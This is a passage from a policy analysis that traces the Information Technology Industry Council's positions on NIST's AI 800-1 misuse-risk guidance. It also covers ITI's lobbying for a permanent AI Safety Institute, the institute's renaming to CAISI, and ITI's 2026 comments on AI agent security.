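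Two longer appendices apply the guidance to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse. In the first, AISI discusses the kinds of attacker, the barriers they face and how a model might help them overcome those barriers. It recommends working with scientific specialists and with government agencies that hold sensitive information about threats. It says that detailed profiles of attackers are needed mainly when a model might extend what malicious people can already do, and that simpler methods are usually enough otherwise. This is close to ITI's principle that testing should match the risk. The two appendices also partly meet ITI's request for guidance specific to dual-use foundation models, since chemical, biological and cyber attacks are among the dangers that define the category.

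The emphasis on marginal risk came from other commenters. The Chamber, SIIA and the AI Alliance wanted AISI to follow a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, which used this standard for open models. The Frontier Model Forum suggested comparing the dangerous information a model provides with what people can already find by searching online. AISI had recommended such comparisons in the first draft, but it didn't state that the guidance applies to marginal risk until the second.

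Measuring marginal risk avoids holding developers responsible for dangers that existed before their models, but the result depends on the baseline. AISI included existing AI models among the alternatives available to an attacker. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can report a small marginal risk while the total danger grows considerably.

AISI also made the guidance easier for developers of open models to follow. The Chamber had feared that the first draft could limit access to the best open models. That draft suggested that developers modify, delay or cancel deployments that were too risky. The second draft no longer mentioned cancellation. It suggested offering a model through an online interface before releasing the weights, and working with hosting platforms afterwards against versions intended for misuse. Neither the press account of ITI's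 comments nor ITI's February filing contains a request about open models or marginal risk, so, as far as the record shows, others prompted these changes.

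## ITI's support for the AI Safety Institute and its successor

ITI sought changes to AI 800-1 while lobbying Congress for a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI), the body that wrote the draft. By then, ITI had been commenting on NIST's AI work for three years and had already raised some of the same points.

### Earlier filings and the consortium

NIST began preparing its AI RMF in 2021, and ITI commented at each stage. In its first filing, ITI (2021) argued that risk depends on context, because the same algorithm may be much more dangerous in one application than in another. It warned that a prescriptive approach could stifle innovation while many of AI's harms were still unknown.

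In April 2022, ITI (2022) added that a lack of data about a risk does not justify halting all development or use of a technology, but it wanted NIST to suggest reasonable precautions for risks that companies cannot measure. The argument against halting would be harder to apply to a dual-use foundation model, because a developer that cannot tell how dangerous its model is may have good reason to wait.

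Later that year, ITI commented on the second draft of the AI RMF and was pleased that NIST had adopted some of its earlier suggestions. It again asked for a separate "Respond" function covering what organisations should do after an AI incident, but NIST did not include one in the final framework.

Two other points in that filing anticipated the debate over AI 800-1. ITI wanted NIST to say more about foreseeable unintended uses, including how someone could use a system inappropriately, how likely that was and what could reduce the risk. It also argued that NIST's definitions gave developers of general-purpose AI too much responsibility for its effects, since deployers largely decide how people use it. ITI made this argument well before AISI wrote its draft, which was aimed mainly at developers.

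ITI also joined AISI's consortium, which began work in February 2024. In a member's statement for AISI's website, it called the institute's work "critical to furthering AI innovation in the United States and globally".

### Two letters to Congress

On 29 July 2024, three days after AISI released its draft, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy non-profit, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. They asked Congress to authorise AISI in law as part of NIST. Gastfriend (2024), in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*, counted more than 45 signatories and said that the Senate committee would consider legislation on AISI later that week. The letter did not name a bill.

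The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, but also the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, two groups that campaign about the dangers of advanced AI. BSA also signed, and later criticised much of AI 800-1 in its comments.

ITI and ARI led a second letter on 21 October, six weeks after comments on the draft closed. This one went to the party leaders in both chambers and asked them to pass legislation before the Congress ended. It named two bills, both of which had bipartisan support and had got through committee:

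- S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, from Senators Cantwell and Young
- H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, led by Representatives Obernolte and Lieu.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* reported over 60 signatories. The new ones included Anthropic, Google, Intel, Hugging Face and SIIA, another critic of the draft. The request was also more specific than in July. They asked Congress for resources as well as legal authority for an institute focused on research and on testing the safety and resilience of AI systems before deployment.

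Both bills lapsed when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so the executive branch could still reorganise AISI without asking Congress.

### Why a trade association would want a permanent institute

ITI explained part of its support in the July letter, where it and the other signatories said that giving the institute a basis in law would ensure that companies of all sizes, and other interested parties, kept a voice in developing standards. ITI used that voice when it commented on AI 800-1, so asking the institute to change its draft was consistent with supporting it.

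The letter's other main argument was that guidance would encourage businesses to adopt AI. It cited a December 2023 survey of small businesses, in which 52% saw data privacy as a barrier and 50% saw regulatory uncertainty as one. Many companies outside the technology industry cannot write their own tests for AI, and the signatories thought AISI could help them. This is plausible, but AI 800-1 was a poor example. AISI wrote it for the developers of the most capable models, and a shop deciding whether to buy a chatbot would find little help in it. Voluntary guidance also could not remove uncertainty about what legislators might do.

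The October letter emphasised foreign competition more. Other governments were setting up AI safety institutes, and the signatories feared that the United States would let other countries write the rules if it didn't have its own institute. ITI's president, Jason Oxman, also said that permanent authorisation would provide certainty about the institute's role.

ITI may have had two other motives, though these are inferences. First, it may have wanted a single national reference point. ITI had told NIST in 2022 that frameworks were harder to apply when their terminology differed, and a permanent federal institute could give states and federal agencies a common text to draw on. But neither letter mentioned conflicting state laws.

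The second reading is that ITI saw voluntary guidance as an alternative to binding rules. In its July letter, ITI noted with approval that NIST has no regulatory authority and has long worked with companies. However, ITI said in its 2021 filing that it had urged the European Union, which was then preparing a binding AI law, to base the technical parts of its regime on voluntary international standards. ITI may therefore accept some regulation if industry helps to write the standards it relies on.

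Influence over those standards can also be worth money. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of later comments to NIST, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) argue that if NIST chooses one technical design, competitors have to build to it and the firm that proposed it gains a lasting advantage. They do not think any one firm could currently dominate the process for AI agents, because the companies commenting work on so many different parts of the technology. ITI's members are similarly mixed, which probably limits how far it can favour a particular design.

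### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He did not say which standards, and AISI had never had the power to impose any.

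CAISI kept much of its predecessor's work. It would write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards and make voluntary agreements with AI developers. It would also test models for national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would remain within NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing and research.

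Other tasks related more to international competition. CAISI would assess rival countries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. It would also help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. That aim is somewhat at odds with ITI's case for consensus standards, which other countries have to agree to.

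ITI welcomed the change, saying that the continued emphasis on voluntary testing would promote innovation and protect national security, according to CIO Dive, a trade news site. Courtney Lang urged the administration to work with Congress so that CAISI and NIST had the resources "to help America win the global AI race". Resources were a concern because the administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget and important staff had left.

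Oxman had already spoken of a "global AI race" in October 2024, when he was urging Congress to authorise AISI, so Lang's language was not entirely new. But in July 2024 Oxman had described building trust in AI as a responsibility shared by industry, civil society and government, and the reported response to CAISI contains nothing similar. The difference is only weak evidence of a change of view, since a trade association would naturally choose words that suited a new administration.

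ARI, ITI's partner in the letters, was also positive. MacKenzie wrote for ARI in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* was more critical, listing the change among several ways technology companies were benefiting from the new administration.

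In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, about reports that CAISI had received instructions to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, the most advanced AI models. His letter (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) does not establish that the reports were true. If they were, the instructions would weaken an argument ITI made in July 2024, that AISI would help businesses by sharing what it learned.

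Dickey's *AI by any other name* reports that on 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

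Control of the centre may also be moving to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A law authorising the institute might not have prevented such changes, but it could have given Congress more say over them.

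### What happened to AI 800-1

NIST does not appear to have finalized, replaced or withdrawn AI 800-1 since comments on the second draft closed.

The latest direct evidence is from 8 January 2026, when CAISI cited AI 800-1 as "2pd" (second public draft) in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). CAISI still referred readers to the draft for guidance on managing risks such as the misuse of AI agents in cyber attacks. NIST's web page *Guidelines* (2024) also lists the second draft, but it is less informative because NIST last updated it in January 2025.

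On 5 December 2026, NIST's list of recent AI news still contained no final AI 800-1. That is weaker evidence, because NIST could have dropped the document without announcing it. The list does include two later documents in the series, AI 800-3 on the statistics of evaluating language models and AI 800-4 on practices and challenges after deployment.

A newer draft overlaps with AI 800-1 more directly. On 24 November 2026, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a request for comments on a document numbered SP 2400-801. Comments are due by 22 February 2027. "Uplift" usually means the extra ability an AI system gives a person, for example someone trying to make a weapon. AISI had covered uplift tests in the evaluation appendix to the second draft of AI 800-1, and it is unclear whether NIST intends the new document to replace that material. Even if it does, evaluating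 uplift is only one part of managing misuse, so the new guidance would not necessarily settle ITI's requests about roles and disclosure.

### ITI's positions in 2026

ITI's known filings to NIST in 2026 concern the security of AI systems more than their misuse. On 30 January, ITI commented on a preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile has three parts: Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI in cyber defence) and Thwart (resisting attacks that use AI).

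ITI again asked for a clearer distinction between developers and deployers, according to Inside Cyber Security's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks* (2026). It also said its members struggled to understand how NIST's many documents related to each other, and asked for guidance on using several frameworks through a single management structure. ITI raised a similar problem in 2022, when it asked NIST to show how the AI RMF overlapped with its privacy and cybersecurity frameworks. The complaint has become stronger because NIST has published much more guidance since then.

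The main new subject was AI agents, systems that can plan and take actions with little human supervision. ITI wanted the profile to cover records of which tasks people had delegated to an agent, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and protection for sensitive data passing through agents. It pointed out that many organisations run several AI systems at once, which makes them very difficult or impossible to check by hand, and suggested that AI could help check them all continuously.

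These requests are more technical than anything in the press account of ITI's comments on AI 800-1. But most of the specific criticisms that Inside Cyber Security reports are about the Secure part of the profile, and none are about Thwart, the part closest to the subject of AI 800-1.

In January, CAISI requested information on AI agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam counted more than 80 substantive comments, filed in March under docket NIST-2025-0035. The most common position, which they attribute to ITI, Amazon, Microsoft and others, was that NIST should add material on agents to its existing frameworks instead of creating a separate one. They also list ITI among the trade associations that wanted the guidance to be voluntary, risk-based and not prescriptive.

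Extending the existing frameworks would let companies keep the controls and terms they already use. But companies would have to reconcile each extension with the other documents, so this would only partly solve the problem ITI described in January. Many commenters considered agents fundamentally different from ordinary software because agents behave less predictably, retain information and act with authority that people have delegated to them. An extension would have to add new controls for these features as well as refer to existing ones.

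NIST was already moving in the direction ITI favoured. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that by May, NIST staff and CAISI had begun to write "overlays", sets of security controls adapted to particular kinds of AI, including agents.

The government was also still working on questions ITI had raised in 2024. In the request for information, CAISI asked what documentation developers should give to companies that build agents on their models, which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities, and how to keep shared information secure. But it told commenters not to send feedback on using agents to carry out cyber attacks, so ITI's answer can't show whether its views on misuse have changed.

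On standards, NIST has moved closer to what ITI wanted in February 2024. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a NIST slide deck from March 2026, lists the agency's contributions to ISO/IEC standards, including a series on testing AI with two parts on red-teaming. Through its Zero Drafts project, NIST also writes early texts with public comment and then submits them to standards bodies. This could speed up standard-setting, though the bodies still have to agree on the final text.

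ITI has no known public position on whether the government should require tests of frontier models. In October 2024, it supported government testing before deployment, and in a June 2025 statement it praised voluntary testing. Its preference for voluntary guidance suggests that it would resist a broad mandate. But it might accept a narrow one for the most dangerous capabilities, particularly if the tests followed agreed standards.
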